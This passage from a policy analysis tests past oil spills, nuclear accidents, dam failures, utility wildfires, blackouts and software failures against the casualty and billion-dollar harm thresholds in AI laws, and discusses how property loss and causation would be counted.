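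Counts that include more kinds of cost are far above the billion-dollar line. By September 2010, BP had already spent about $8 billion on capping the well, cleanup, grants and early claims, according to RTTNews' *BP Says Oil Spill Costs Rise To $8 Bln*.

### Whether damage to nature is loss of property

In US law, nobody owns a wild pelican or a fish in the sea, though governments manage wildlife on the public's behalf. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lists damage to natural resources separately from damage to "real or personal property". BP's accounts similarly list $3.2 billion still owed for natural resource damages separately from settled claims for economic loss and property damage. The AI laws mention only property, so a court could conclude that the legislators left natural resources out.

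Governments own much of the coast, including beaches, marshes, wildlife refuges and the seabed near the shore. The AI laws do not limit property to what is privately owned, so oil that kills a public marsh damages property just as oil that ruins a private garden does.

Fishery losses fall between property loss and direct economic loss. When officials close a fishing ground, a boat owner loses income but keeps the boat, so the loss is economic. A fishing quota that its owner can sell is arguably intangible property, and a spill that destroys the fish could make it worthless.

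The most sensible reading of property loss includes damaged public land but not wild animals or open water. Deepwater Horizon's property loss would then probably cross the billion-dollar line even in 2010 dollars, because more than half of the restoration money was for habitat, much of it coastal marsh. Restoration spending is an imperfect measure of damage, but only a small part of it would need to count as property loss to reach a billion dollars.

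### Exxon Valdez

The Exxon Valdez is a harder case because the property damage was so small. The tanker hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound on March 24, 1989. Nobody died in the grounding. About 260,000 barrels of oil spilled and spread along 1,300 miles of coast, according to Claims Journal. Damage to the ship was about $25 million and the lost oil was worth about $3 million, which together come to roughly $75 million in today's dollars.

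Exxon had spent more than $2 billion on the Exxon Valdez clean-up by 1991, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *KEY EXXON VALDEZ CLAIMS SETTLED FOR $1 BILLION*. That puts the total cost far above the billion-dollar line. Direct economic loss is also above it if at least half of the clean-up spending counts as emergency spending.

The widely quoted billion-dollar settlement in the headline of EPA's *Exxon to Pay Record One Billion Dollars in Criminal Fines* (1991) combines criminal fines with civil damages, so it does not measure property loss. The final terms were $900 million for the civil claims and $125 million for the criminal case, according to the Alaska Department of Law. Of the civil money, $173.2 million reimbursed governments and $39.9 million reimbursed Exxon for work already done, according to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Restoration Plan*. The remaining $687 million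 is about $1.6 billion in today's dollars, so the spill might cross the billion-dollar line for property loss if all the damage to nature counted as property damage. The state and federal governments asked for another $92 million in 2006 but dropped the claim in 2015.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure partly melted the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The small release of radiation had no detectable health effects, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

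The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never ran again. It had cost $700 million to build and had been in service for only 90 days, 1/120 of its expected life, according to *TMI Update* (2024), from the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Depreciation therefore hardly affects the size of the loss, unlike for Baltimore's Key Bridge, which was 47 years old when it collapsed. The $700 million is below the billion-dollar line in 1979 dollars but above it after inflation, at about $3 billion today.

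Removing the fuel cost another $1 billion, paid by electricity customers, taxpayers and the nuclear industry, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Three Mile Island-2*. Dismantling the unit will cost an estimated $1.3 billion, and the fund for the work held $800 million, both in 2018 dollars, according to Decommissioning Collaborative's *Three Mile Island 2*. Only part of the dismantling cost is due to the accident, since every reactor owner eventually has to pay for dismantling. The plant's other reactor was undamaged but did not restart until October 1985, so its owner also lost years of electricity sales.

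### Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off northeastern Japan caused a tsunami, and together they left about 18,000 people dead or missing. The tsunami also flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out its backup power. The cooling systems failed, and three reactor cores melted. The natural disaster and the nuclear accident need separate counts. A workable rule is to attribute to the accident only the harm that people would have escaped if the plant had kept its cooling.

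Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. It did so in deciding a compensation claim, which requires less proof than a scientific study. Later cancers are as hard to detect as those after Chernobyl. A United Nations scientific committee has found no documented harm to residents' health from the radiation itself.

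The evacuation was much deadlier. A parliamentary inquiry found that at least 60 patients from nearby hospitals and care homes had died by the end of March 2011 from problems related to the move. Fukushima Prefecture has since recognized about 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, from causes such as stress and interrupted medical care.

The earthquake and tsunami would have caused some of Fukushima's disaster-related deaths even without the nuclear evacuation. In Miyagi and Iwate, two neighboring prefectures that the tsunami hit harder, there was about one disaster-related death for every ten direct deaths. At that rate, Fukushima's 1,600 or so direct deaths would have led to about 160 related ones. The evacuation may therefore explain more than 2,000 deaths, although the comparison is rough.

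Fukushima crosses the fifty-casualty line if evacuation deaths count. These deaths should count, because the evacuation was a response to the accident. Counting only radiation deaths would put Fukushima far below the line.

The accident also crosses the billion-dollar line by every monetary measure. In December 2023 the government raised its estimate of the total cost to ¥23.4 trillion, then about $160 billion. Compensation accounts for ¥9.2 trillion, decommissioning for ¥8 trillion, and cleaning land and storing contaminated soil for the rest. About 150,000 people left their homes, or roughly 50,000 households, assuming three people per household. An average property loss of $20,000 per household would total a billion dollars, without counting the reactors.

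### Two dam failures in Brazil

Mines often store their wet waste, called tailings, behind dams. On November 5, 2015, the Fundão dam near Mariana, Brazil, collapsed and released about 40 million cubic meters of tailings. The dam belonged to Samarco, a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP. The flood killed 19 people, buried the village of Bento Rodrigues and ran more than 600 kilometers down the Doce River to the Atlantic.

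In October 2024 the companies and Brazilian authorities signed a settlement worth R$170 billion, about $30 billion, including R$38 billion that the companies had already spent. In November 2025 the High Court in London found BHP liable in a separate case, with damages to be decided at a later trial. The settlement covers river restoration, public services and compensation, so its total does not establish whether property loss alone passed a billion dollars, although broader measures of the cost clearly did.

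On January 25, 2019, another tailings dam collapsed at a Vale mine in Brumadinho, in the same state. It released less than a third as much waste as Fundão but killed about 270 people. Many were workers at lunch in a canteen below the dam, and the warning sirens did not sound. Most residents of Bento Rodrigues had been able to run uphill when Fundão collapsed.

Brumadinho crosses both lines, although it is uncertain whether property loss alone exceeded $1 billion. Vale agreed in 2021 to a settlement of R$37.7 billion, or about $7 billion. Its iron ore output also fell by 83 million tonnes in 2019, largely because of shutdowns at other mines with similar dams. At $90 a tonne, that ore would have sold for about $7.5 billion. The Samarco disaster killed one-fourteenth as many people but polluted a longer stretch of river, and its settlement was more than three times as large as Brumadinho's,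 even allowing for inflation.

### Why costs outgrow the physical damage

| Accident | Deaths | Casualty line | Property loss over $1 billion? | Main figure for wider costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | None | Misses | Yes, in today's dollars | $1 billion to remove fuel |
| Exxon Valdez | None in the grounding | Misses | Only if nature counts | Over $2 billion for clean-up |
| Deepwater Horizon | 11 | Misses | Probably | About $67 billion |
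| Fukushima Daiichi | 1 from radiation, probably over 2,000 from evacuation | Crosses if evacuation deaths count | Yes | About $160 billion |
| Samarco | 19 | Misses | Unclear | About $30 billion |
| Brumadinho | About 270 | Crosses | Unclear | About $7 billion |

Destroyed equipment rarely costs a billion dollars, even in the oil and gas industry. The industry's 100 largest property losses over five decades totaled $43.2 billion, an average of $432 million, according to figures from the insurance broker Marsh in Intelligent Insurer's *Largest losses for energy sector occurred in past two years* (2020). The two largest losses on Marsh's 2010 list, the Piper Alpha platform and a Texas petrochemical plant, each exceeded a billion dollars, as Insurance Journal's *Marsh Concludes Energy Sector Applies Risk Lessons from Past Losses* (2010) reports. Marsh's *The 100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon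 industry* excludes business interruption and liability claims but includes clean-up costs, so its figures can overstate property loss.

Most of the extra cost in these accidents came from contamination. Oil, radioactive material and tailings spread far beyond the site, and removing them can take decades. Lost production adds more, especially when regulators also close undamaged plants. The law determines how much of the harm a company must pay for. The maximum US penalty for an oil spill depends on the number of barrels, and BP's penalty was about $1,700 for each barrel that reached the Gulf, more than 20 times what the oil was worth. BP could have owed that penalty even if everyone had escaped from the rig.

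Accidents like these fall below a casualty line because few people were in danger at the start. Deepwater Horizon had 126 people aboard, but its oil reached the coasts of five states. People can also leave a contaminated area, but its land and buildings stay contaminated. Evacuation is expensive and, as Fukushima showed, can itself be deadly, but a well-run evacuation reduces deaths while adding to the total cost. After the most successful emergency responses, a disaster may therefore cross only the dollar line.

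Even the billion-dollar line in the AI laws could miss some of these accidents. If an AI-enabled cyberattack caused a spill like the Exxon Valdez's, the ship and its cargo would be worth far less than a billion dollars, so whether the spill met the threshold would depend on how a court classified the coastline. A legislature could cover such spills by adding natural resource damage and clean-up costs to the definition.

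## Power lines that start fires and power grids that fail

Electrical equipment has caused two kinds of very large disaster. A power line can start a wildfire that burns down a town, as happened in Paradise, California, in 2018 and Lahaina, Hawaii, in 2023. Both fires crossed the fifty-casualty and billion-dollar thresholds. A power grid can also shut down, which does little direct damage but leaves millions of people without heat, light or working medical equipment.

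Weather makes these disasters harder to measure against the thresholds than an oil spill or a reactor accident. On a calm, damp day, a spark might burn only a few square yards of grass, and a power cut in mild weather is mostly a nuisance. Anyone applying the thresholds therefore has to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the equipment and how much to wind, drought or cold.

### The Camp Fire

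Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California, owned a high-voltage line through the Feather River Canyon. On one of its towers, a curved piece of metal called a C-hook kept a live cable away from the steel frame. The fire started and spread like this on November 8, 2018:

1. The hook, which had been wearing away for decades, snapped.
2. The cable swung against the tower.
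3. Electricity arced between the cable and the steel, and melted metal fell into dry vegetation.
4. Fierce wind scattered embers the size of softballs, according to KPBS.
5. Within about two hours the fire had reached Paradise, a town of about 26,000 people, where traffic jammed the few roads out.

State investigators traced the failure to years of inadequate inspection and maintenance, according to KQED's *State Probe Says PG&E Missed Deadly Flaw on Line* (2019), which describes the tower as nearly a century old. They found 12 violations and thought a worker who climbed the tower might have noticed the worn hook (KTVU's *PG&E failed to inspect aging tower before deadly Camp Fire*).

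The fire killed 85 people and destroyed 18,804 buildings, according to UPI (2019). In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully causing a fire, BTW Media reports. The fine was about $3.5 million, roughly $41,000 per death.

The insurance broker Aon puts the loss at $12.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *LA county wildfires are likely the costliest in US history*. Even without that estimate, the property loss was clearly over a billion dollars, because the total would be lower only if the destroyed buildings were worth less than about $53,000 each on average. PG&E's bankruptcy settlements, worth about $25.5 billion, are a poor measure of the loss because they also covered earlier fires.

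### Lahaina

On August 8, 2023, strong winds broke a Hawaiian Electric power line above Lahaina, on Maui. At about 6:35 a.m. current flowed through the broken line again, and sparks lit overgrown vegetation. Firefighters soaked the area, believed the fire was out and left in the early afternoon. Just before 3 p.m. flames appeared again nearby, and the wind drove them through the town to the sea.

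Hawaiian Electric accepted that its equipment had started the morning fire but argued that the afternoon fire was separate, since its lines there had been off for more than six hours. In October 2024, investigators from the Maui Fire Department and the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded instead that smoldering material from the first fire had rekindled. On their account both fires had the same trigger, so Lahaina counts as a single incident.

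The fire killed 102 people, twice the number needed to cross the casualty line, and destroyed about 2,200 buildings. The loss was about $6 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wildfires Causing $1 Billion in Damage Have Jumped in Frequency* (2026).

In 2024 the defendants agreed to settle for about $4 billion. Hawaiian Electric's share was about $1.99 billion, and the rest came from the state, the county, a large landowner and several other companies. The amounts depended partly on what each party could afford, so Hawaiian Electric's half is weak evidence that its equipment caused half the harm.

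### The Eaton fire

The Eaton fire started on January 7, 2025, beneath a transmission tower that Southern California Edison had not used since 1971. It destroyed much of Altadena, a suburb of Los Angeles.

The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026) attributes the Eaton Fire to electrical arcing on an idle tower, following an 18-month investigation with the state fire agency. Hot metal particles fell into dry brush at about 6:11 p.m., according to *Official CAL FIRE Report Blames Edison for Eaton Fire* (2026), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represents fire victims.

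It is less certain how a disconnected line came to carry current. According to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026), lawyers suing Edison say a surge on a nearby active line created a magnetic field that briefly put current into the disconnected one. This is physically plausible, since transformers also use changing magnetic fields to pass power between wires that don't touch. Edison has not accepted full responsibility, but its chief executive told investors in July 2026 that no other viable explanation had appeared.

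Other equipment besides the idle tower also failed that day. NPR (2025) found that smaller lines serving Altadena homes began malfunctioning as early as 11 a.m., and that at least one fire linked to them started hours before the main one.

#### The lawsuits

More than 32,000 plaintiffs had sued Edison by August 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). The first jury trial is due in late January 2027. The trial will cover inverse condemnation, a California doctrine that can make a utility pay for all property damage from a fire its equipment started, even if the utility was not negligent. Edison argues that a line idle for more than half a century is no longer the kind of public infrastructure the doctrine covers. In October the judge refused to decide the point in Edison's favor before trial, and had earlier turned down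 a similar request from insurers.

A criminal case is also possible. The investigators' report lists eight apparent violations tied to Edison, with the details redacted because the district attorney is still reviewing the evidence (Firehouse's *Arc from Tower Sparked Deadly '25 Eaton Fire, Probe Shows*).

Meanwhile, Edison has been paying people who agree not to sue. *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon, 2026) reports 5,000 claims and 2,900 offers by October 1, about 80% of which were accepted. But the claims covered only about a quarter of the nearly 6,000 properties where a building burned down. *Wildfire Lawsuits Against Utilities Fuel a Debate Over Who Should Pay* (Dickie, 2026) reports that California and other western states are considering protections for utilities.

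#### The toll and the losses

The Eaton fire officially killed 19 people, well below the deaths-only line. Indirect deaths might still put it over the casualty line, but the excess-death study of Los Angeles combines Eaton with the Palisades fire.

Eaton crosses the dollar line easily. Its share of the combined losses in Los Angeles depends on what the estimate includes:

| Measure | Eaton | Palisades | Eaton's share |
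|---|---|---|---|
| Official deaths | 19 | 12 | 61% |
| Property losses | $7.8 billion | $22 billion | 26% |
| Wider losses | About $25–28 billion | About $36–37 billion | About 40–43% |

The property figures come from KTLA's *Real estate losses from the Palisades, Eaton wildfires could top $30 billion*. The high end of the wider losses comes from the broker Gallagher Re, whose figure hatrack (2025) reposted in *January 2025 LA Fires Hit $65 Billion*. The low end for Eaton comes from subtracting Climate Central's figure for Palisades, $36.3 billion, from the $61.2 billion that its *2025 in Review* (2026) gives for all the Los Angeles fires, which leaves about $25 billion for Eaton and a few small fires.

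Edison's compensation program provides a rough check on these numbers. It calculated average compensation of $1.95 million per destroyed home before subtracting insurance, which would come to nearly $12 billion for 6,000 properties. That total should exceed the property figure because it also includes losses beyond the buildings, such as the loss of use of a home.

Southern California Edison's settlements over the Eaton Fire are so far much smaller than the damage. Its parent company, Edison International (2026), had recorded $1.6 billion in settlements by June 30 and said it could not yet estimate the total. The utility agreed to pay one insurer 52 cents per dollar claimed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Southern California Edison Enters Eaton Fire Settlement Pact* (2025).

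### Billion-dollar wildfires since 1980

Until 2026, the main American database of expensive disasters combined each season's wildfires into one event, which made it nearly useless for a test based on single incidents. In November 2026, Climate Central, which now runs the database, published *Billion-Dollar U.S. Wildfires*, which gives figures for individual fires.

From 1980 to September 2026, 31 US wildfires each caused at least $1 billion in damage, adjusted for inflation. Together they cost nearly $186 billion and killed an estimated 373 people. Twenty-six happened from 2007 onward, about 1.3 a year, compared with five in the previous 20 years. California had 23 of the 31 fires and about 90% of the losses.

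Billion-dollar wildfires now happen almost every year in the US, but in more than four decades only two, the Camp Fire and Lahaina, have also crossed the casualty line on deaths alone. Each killed more than 50 people, and together they account for about half of all the deaths.

The 31 fires had many causes, including lightning and arson, so electrical equipment starts at most 1.3 such fires a year on average. Adam Smith, who leads the database, blames the increase on both climate change and the building of valuable homes near wildland. Both could have contributed even if power lines had not become less safe.

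### The 2003 Northeast blackout

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The blackout started in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy used software to warn its operators of problems on the grid.

1. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software froze. Two parts of the program had tried to change the same data at the same moment, an error called a race condition. Nothing told the operators that the alarms had stopped.
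2. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. Each line switched itself off.
3. The electricity moved to other lines, which overloaded and switched off too.
4. Just before 4:06 p.m. another major line shut down. Power surged along other routes around Lake Erie, and generators disconnected to protect themselves.
5. By 4:13 p.m. more than 500 generating units had stopped.

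The software fault was only one of the reasons the grid failed. If FirstEnergy had trimmed the trees, the three lines would probably have stayed in service. But the operators had no alarms for more than an hour and a half while they still had time to act. A joint US and Canadian task force concluded that deliberately cutting power to part of the Cleveland and Akron area before 4:06 p.m. could have saved the rest of the grid. The regional organization that oversaw FirstEnergy might have warned it, but one of the organization's monitoring tools was not working for much of the afternoon.

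Most estimates of the blackout's cost fall between $4 billion and $10 billion. Anderson Economic Group, a Michigan consultancy, estimated $6.4 billion, about two-thirds of it income lost by workers and investors. Spoiled or lost goods, the category closest to property loss, accounted for only $380 million to $940 million, or roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion in today's dollars. The blackout clearly crosses the billion-dollar line if all direct economic losses count, but it may not if only property losses do.

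Early reports linked about 11 deaths to the blackout, six of them in New York City. In a 2012 study, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 excess deaths in the city. Accidental deaths more than doubled during the outage, and deaths from disease rose by 25%.

The gap is believable because people readily connect a death in a candle fire with a power failure, but hardly ever a heart attack on a hot staircase. Deaths also stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout did not simply kill people who would have died a few days later anyway.

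The blackout probably crossed the casualty line, though the identified deaths are far below it. The best estimate for New York City alone is over the line. But the 95% range for the rise in deaths from disease is 12% to 41%, and at the low end the city's total could be just under 51. Deaths elsewhere would add to the blackout's total.

### Winter Storm Uri

In February 2021 a long freeze hit Texas, which gets much of its electricity from natural gas. Ice blocked gas wells and pipes, so power stations ran short of fuel. Instruments and water pipes at the power stations froze as well. As the electricity supply shrank, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered power cuts. Some of these cuts hit gas facilities that nobody had registered as essential, and those facilities then produced even less gas.

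Federal investigators attributed 44% of the unplanned failures and reductions at generating units to freezing and 31% to fuel problems. Wind turbines iced up too, but more than half of the units that failed were gas-fired. On February 15 the Texas grid came within about four and a half minutes of a total collapse. ERCOT prevented the collapse by cutting power to more customers, which left many homes without heat for days.

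The Texas health department attributes 246 deaths to the storm:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Exposure to extreme cold | 161 |
| Worsening of existing illness | 25 |
| Vehicle crashes | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fires | 10 |
| Falls | 9 |

BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 excess deaths in Texas, with a range of 426 to 978. Even the low end is far above the fifty-casualty line.

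The cost estimates vary even more. Insurers expected to pay about $10 billion in Texas, much of it for burst pipes. The federal disaster database lists $24 billion for the whole storm, including other states. An analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited $80 billion to $130 billion for Texas alone, and the Perryman Group, a Texas consultancy, estimated up to $295 billion.

The highest figures include indirect losses over many years and are hard to check. Some tallies also include what utilities paid for electricity, which ERCOT's market priced at $9,000 per megawatt-hour for days, hundreds of times the usual price. Those payments moved money from buyers to sellers without destroying anything. Insurance claims are the best guide to property loss, and they total about ten times the billion-dollar line.

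### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds. Restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* explains that the immediate cause of the outage was an uncontrolled rise in voltage, starting at 12:32 p.m. The rise made power plants in Spain disconnect, and the Iberian grid then lost synchronization with the rest of Europe's. Plants disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment, but some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss could push the voltage higher and make more plants disconnect.

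ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate the Iberian blackout. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in output and generator disconnections, and found no single root cause. The association's board chair had said earlier that nothing pointed to a cyberattack, according to IENE's *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says*.

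News reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, including three members of one Spanish family who breathed fumes from a generator. That is far below the fifty-casualty line, although an excess-death study could find more, as one did in New York.

Spain's main employers' group estimated that the blackout cost €1.6 billion, or about $1.8 billion, and a bank's early estimate was as high as €4.5 billion. Nearly all of this was lost output. Early estimates of insured losses ranged from €100 million to €300 million, so the blackout crosses the billion-dollar line if all direct economic loss counts, but almost certainly not if only property loss does.

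### Dividing the harm between weather and equipment

Subtracting a percentage of the harm for the weather doesn't work well for fires. The Camp Fire would not have started without the broken hook, and firefighters could probably have stopped it while it was small if there had been no wind. Removing either cause removes nearly all the harm, so by this reasoning each is responsible for almost 100% of it.

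The rule used for Fukushima is better. It counts only the harm people would have avoided if the equipment had kept working. Under it, all the harm from a fire that a power line started counts, unless something else would have burned the same place that day.

Other sparks might have caused the same harm in Paradise and Altadena. A second fire started near Paradise that morning when vegetation hit another PG&E line, and the main fire overtook it. Altadena had earlier problems with smaller lines. Those sparks also came from the utilities' equipment, so the harm would still be attributable to the technology.

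The rule excludes some of Uri's deaths, because a freeze kills people even when the power stays on. But even if the outages caused only a third of the deaths from cold, and none of the 31 from crashes and falls or those from illness, fire or carbon monoxide, that leaves about 54 deaths, enough to cross the casualty line. The true number is probably much higher, since people who burn charcoal indoors or run a generator in a garage usually do so because they have no power.

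Some pipes would have burst even in heated homes. But the property loss would fall below a billion dollars only if the cold alone had caused about 90% of the insurance claims.

There is almost nothing to remove from the other two blackouts, because August 14, 2003 was warm but not extreme for Ohio, and the weather in Spain was mild.

Someone who still prefers percentages can ask how large the equipment's share must be for each disaster to cross a line:

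| Disaster | Deaths | Share needed to reach 51 | Loss | Share needed to pass $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Fire | 85 | 60% | $12.5 billion | 8% |
| Lahaina | 102 | 50% | $6 billion | 17% |
| Eaton | 19 | Misses even at 100% | $7.8 billion | 13% |
| 2003 blackout | About 90 in New York | 57% | $6.4 billion, mostly lost income | 16% |
| Uri | 246 | 21% | About $10 billion in claims | 10% |
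| Spain and Portugal | About 8 | Misses even at 100% | $1.8 billion, mostly lost output | 56% |

If half the harm were attributed to weather and half to equipment, equipment would account for 42 or 43 deaths in the Camp Fire, below the fifty-casualty line, and 51 in Lahaina, one above it. The dollar results are much less sensitive to this split. Only the Iberian blackout would fall below a billion dollars, and weather had little to do with that blackout.

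California's utility regulator may have to make a similar judgment about money. Even if it finds that Edison acted imprudently before the Eaton fire, it can let the company recover some of its costs based on wind, humidity, evacuation timing and the number of firefighters available. Evacuation timing could matter a lot, because nearly all the victims died in west Altadena, where evacuation orders came about nine hours after the fire started. Edison has also sued public and private bodies that it says made the losses worse. These proceedings determine who pays, without changing the size of the disaster.

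Utilities knew about the kind of weather involved in these disasters, so the case for a large weather discount is weak here, even though nobody can build a grid to survive every storm. After a similar freeze in 2011, federal investigators urged Texas power companies to prepare for cold. California utilities can cut the power before a windstorm, although they do so as a last resort because a planned blackout also puts people at risk.

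The wording of the AI laws also supports counting the whole toll. California's definition covers conduct that will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, even if it isn't the only cause. A worn hook that started a fire in high wind would meet that description, and all 85 deaths would count.

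## Software failures and trading crashes

AI models are software, so failures of ordinary software are the closest precedent for AI accidents. Software can kill more than 50 people at once when it controls something large, as the flight-control software MCAS did in the two 737 MAX crashes. The other best-known fatal software faults each killed fewer people. Losses above a billion dollars are more common, but property damage made up little of them.

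### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses delivered between June 1985 and January 1987 by the eleven machines in the US and Canada.

The machine had two modes. It treated shallow tumors with a weak beam of electrons. For deeper tumors, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays, which a filter then spread and weakened. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The danger was that the strong beam might come on without the target and filter in front of it.

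That happened to two patients in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons.
2. The program began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. She corrected the letter and finished editing before the eight seconds were up.
4. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part had stopped checking for changes, so it kept the X-ray settings.
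5. She turned on the beam, and it hit the patient at full strength.

The screen showed only "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low. The operator was used to harmless faults, so with the first patient she pressed the key to continue. He may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

This was a race condition, the same type of error that froze the alarms before the 2003 blackout. A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. On every 256th pass, a counter rolled over to zero, which made the program skip a check on the turntable's position.

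An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug that caused the Tyler accidents, but it had separate safety circuits that kept the beam off, so the bug only blew fuses. AECL left many of those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. The company's safety analysis ignored programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

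Three patients died from complications of the overdoses. A fourth died of cancer, and the other two survived with injuries. Each accident harmed one person, and the six together are still far below the fifty-casualty line.

### The Patriot clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where American soldiers were living. It killed 28 of them. A Patriot missile battery that was supposed to defend the area never fired, because of an error in how its computer handled time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by auditors who work for the US Congress, explains the fault:

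1. The computer counted the time since it had started up in tenths of a second.
2. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, so the result was slightly wrong.
3. The error was only about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, but it grew for as long as the computer kept running.
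4. The radar therefore searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

| Hours since startup | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in search area (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the error was large enough for the system to lose track of a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The system's designers had expected each battery to move often and run for only a few hours in each place.

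The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. On February 11 it received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after the system had run for eight hours. Officials corrected the software but did not work out how long the old version could run before it failed. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

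The 28 deaths at Dhahran are too few to meet the deaths-only test, but adding serious injuries brings the total above the casualty line. The US Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* counts 100 injured, "about half of them seriously", which makes about 78 deaths and serious injuries. A medical paper, *Casualty management* (1999), reports that 110 soldiers went to hospital. Only 23 of them would need to have been seriously injured to bring the total above 50.

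It is much less clear how many of these casualties the software caused. Iraq fired the missile, and a working Patriot might have missed it. The Scud was breaking up as it fell, and analysts still dispute how many Scuds the Patriots destroyed during the war. The rule used for Fukushima counts only harm that a working system would have prevented. A working battery would have needed about a 65% chance of stopping the warhead for the expected number of preventable casualties, out of 78, to reach 51.

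### Software failures measured in money

The table gives the main published figure for each case, not adjusted for inflation. The figures measure different things, so the table does not rank the cases.

| Case | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | $370–500 million | Property loss |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $460 million | Trading loss |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Mostly direct economic loss |
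| Phoenix, from 2016 | C$5.1 billion (about $3.7 billion) | Total cost |
| Horizon, from 1999 | Over £1 billion ($1.35 billion) | Compensation, part of total cost |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | Direct economic loss |
| Microsoft 365 outage, 2026 | $100–700 million | Insured loss |

Ariane 5 is the simplest case because the loss was a rocket and its cargo. The European rocket first flew on June 4, 1996, carrying four scientific satellites. Its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. About 37 seconds into the flight, a value related to Ariane 5's horizontal speed exceeded 32,767, the largest number the software could store for it, and the guidance computer shut down.

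The calculation that failed served no purpose after liftoff. The backup computer could not take over because it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side, and the rocket broke up.

The usual estimates of the Ariane 5 loss are well below a billion dollars in 1996 money. In today's dollars, they run from about $0.8 billion to just over $1 billion, so only the highest puts the loss over the billion-dollar line.

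### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2016 Canada's federal government replaced its 40-year-old pay system with one called Phoenix. *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, describes two decisions that together caused problems. The government kept its many complicated pay rules, which Phoenix could not always apply without manual work. It also replaced about 1,200 pay adviser jobs in individual departments with 550 at one center in New Brunswick.

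The new center could not keep up with the corrections. Some employees received too little pay, some too much and some none. A Senate committee found that the problems had affected more than half of the government's 290,000 public servants, according to IT World Canada's *Phoenix failure will cost government $2.2 billion*. In September 2025 the center still had a backlog of more than 233,000 pay transactions, two-thirds of them over a year old.

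The government had expected Phoenix to save C$70 million a year. *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official* (Duggan, 2025) reports that fixing the system's problems had cost C$5.1 billion by June 2025. Annual spending rose from C$713.7 million in 2021–22, according to the Government of Canada's accounts for that year, to C$937.5 million in 2024–25, according to its *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)*. A replacement will cost at least another C$4.2 billion, though the government would eventually have had to buy a new system anyway. Later totals may be harder to find, because the Treasury Board has recommended that the government stop publishing the costs, according to *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement from the public service union PSAC.

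Most of the money was spent on extra staff and repairs to the system. The closest thing to property loss is the pay that went to the wrong people or never arrived. In 2017 the auditor general found more than C$520 million in uncorrected underpayments and overpayments. That is less than half of the US$1 billion line, and some of it was recoverable.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. Bugs sometimes made a branch's records show more cash than the branch had. In 2015, for example, a user in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded an £8,000 cash transfer and kept pressing Enter because the screen seemed frozen. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

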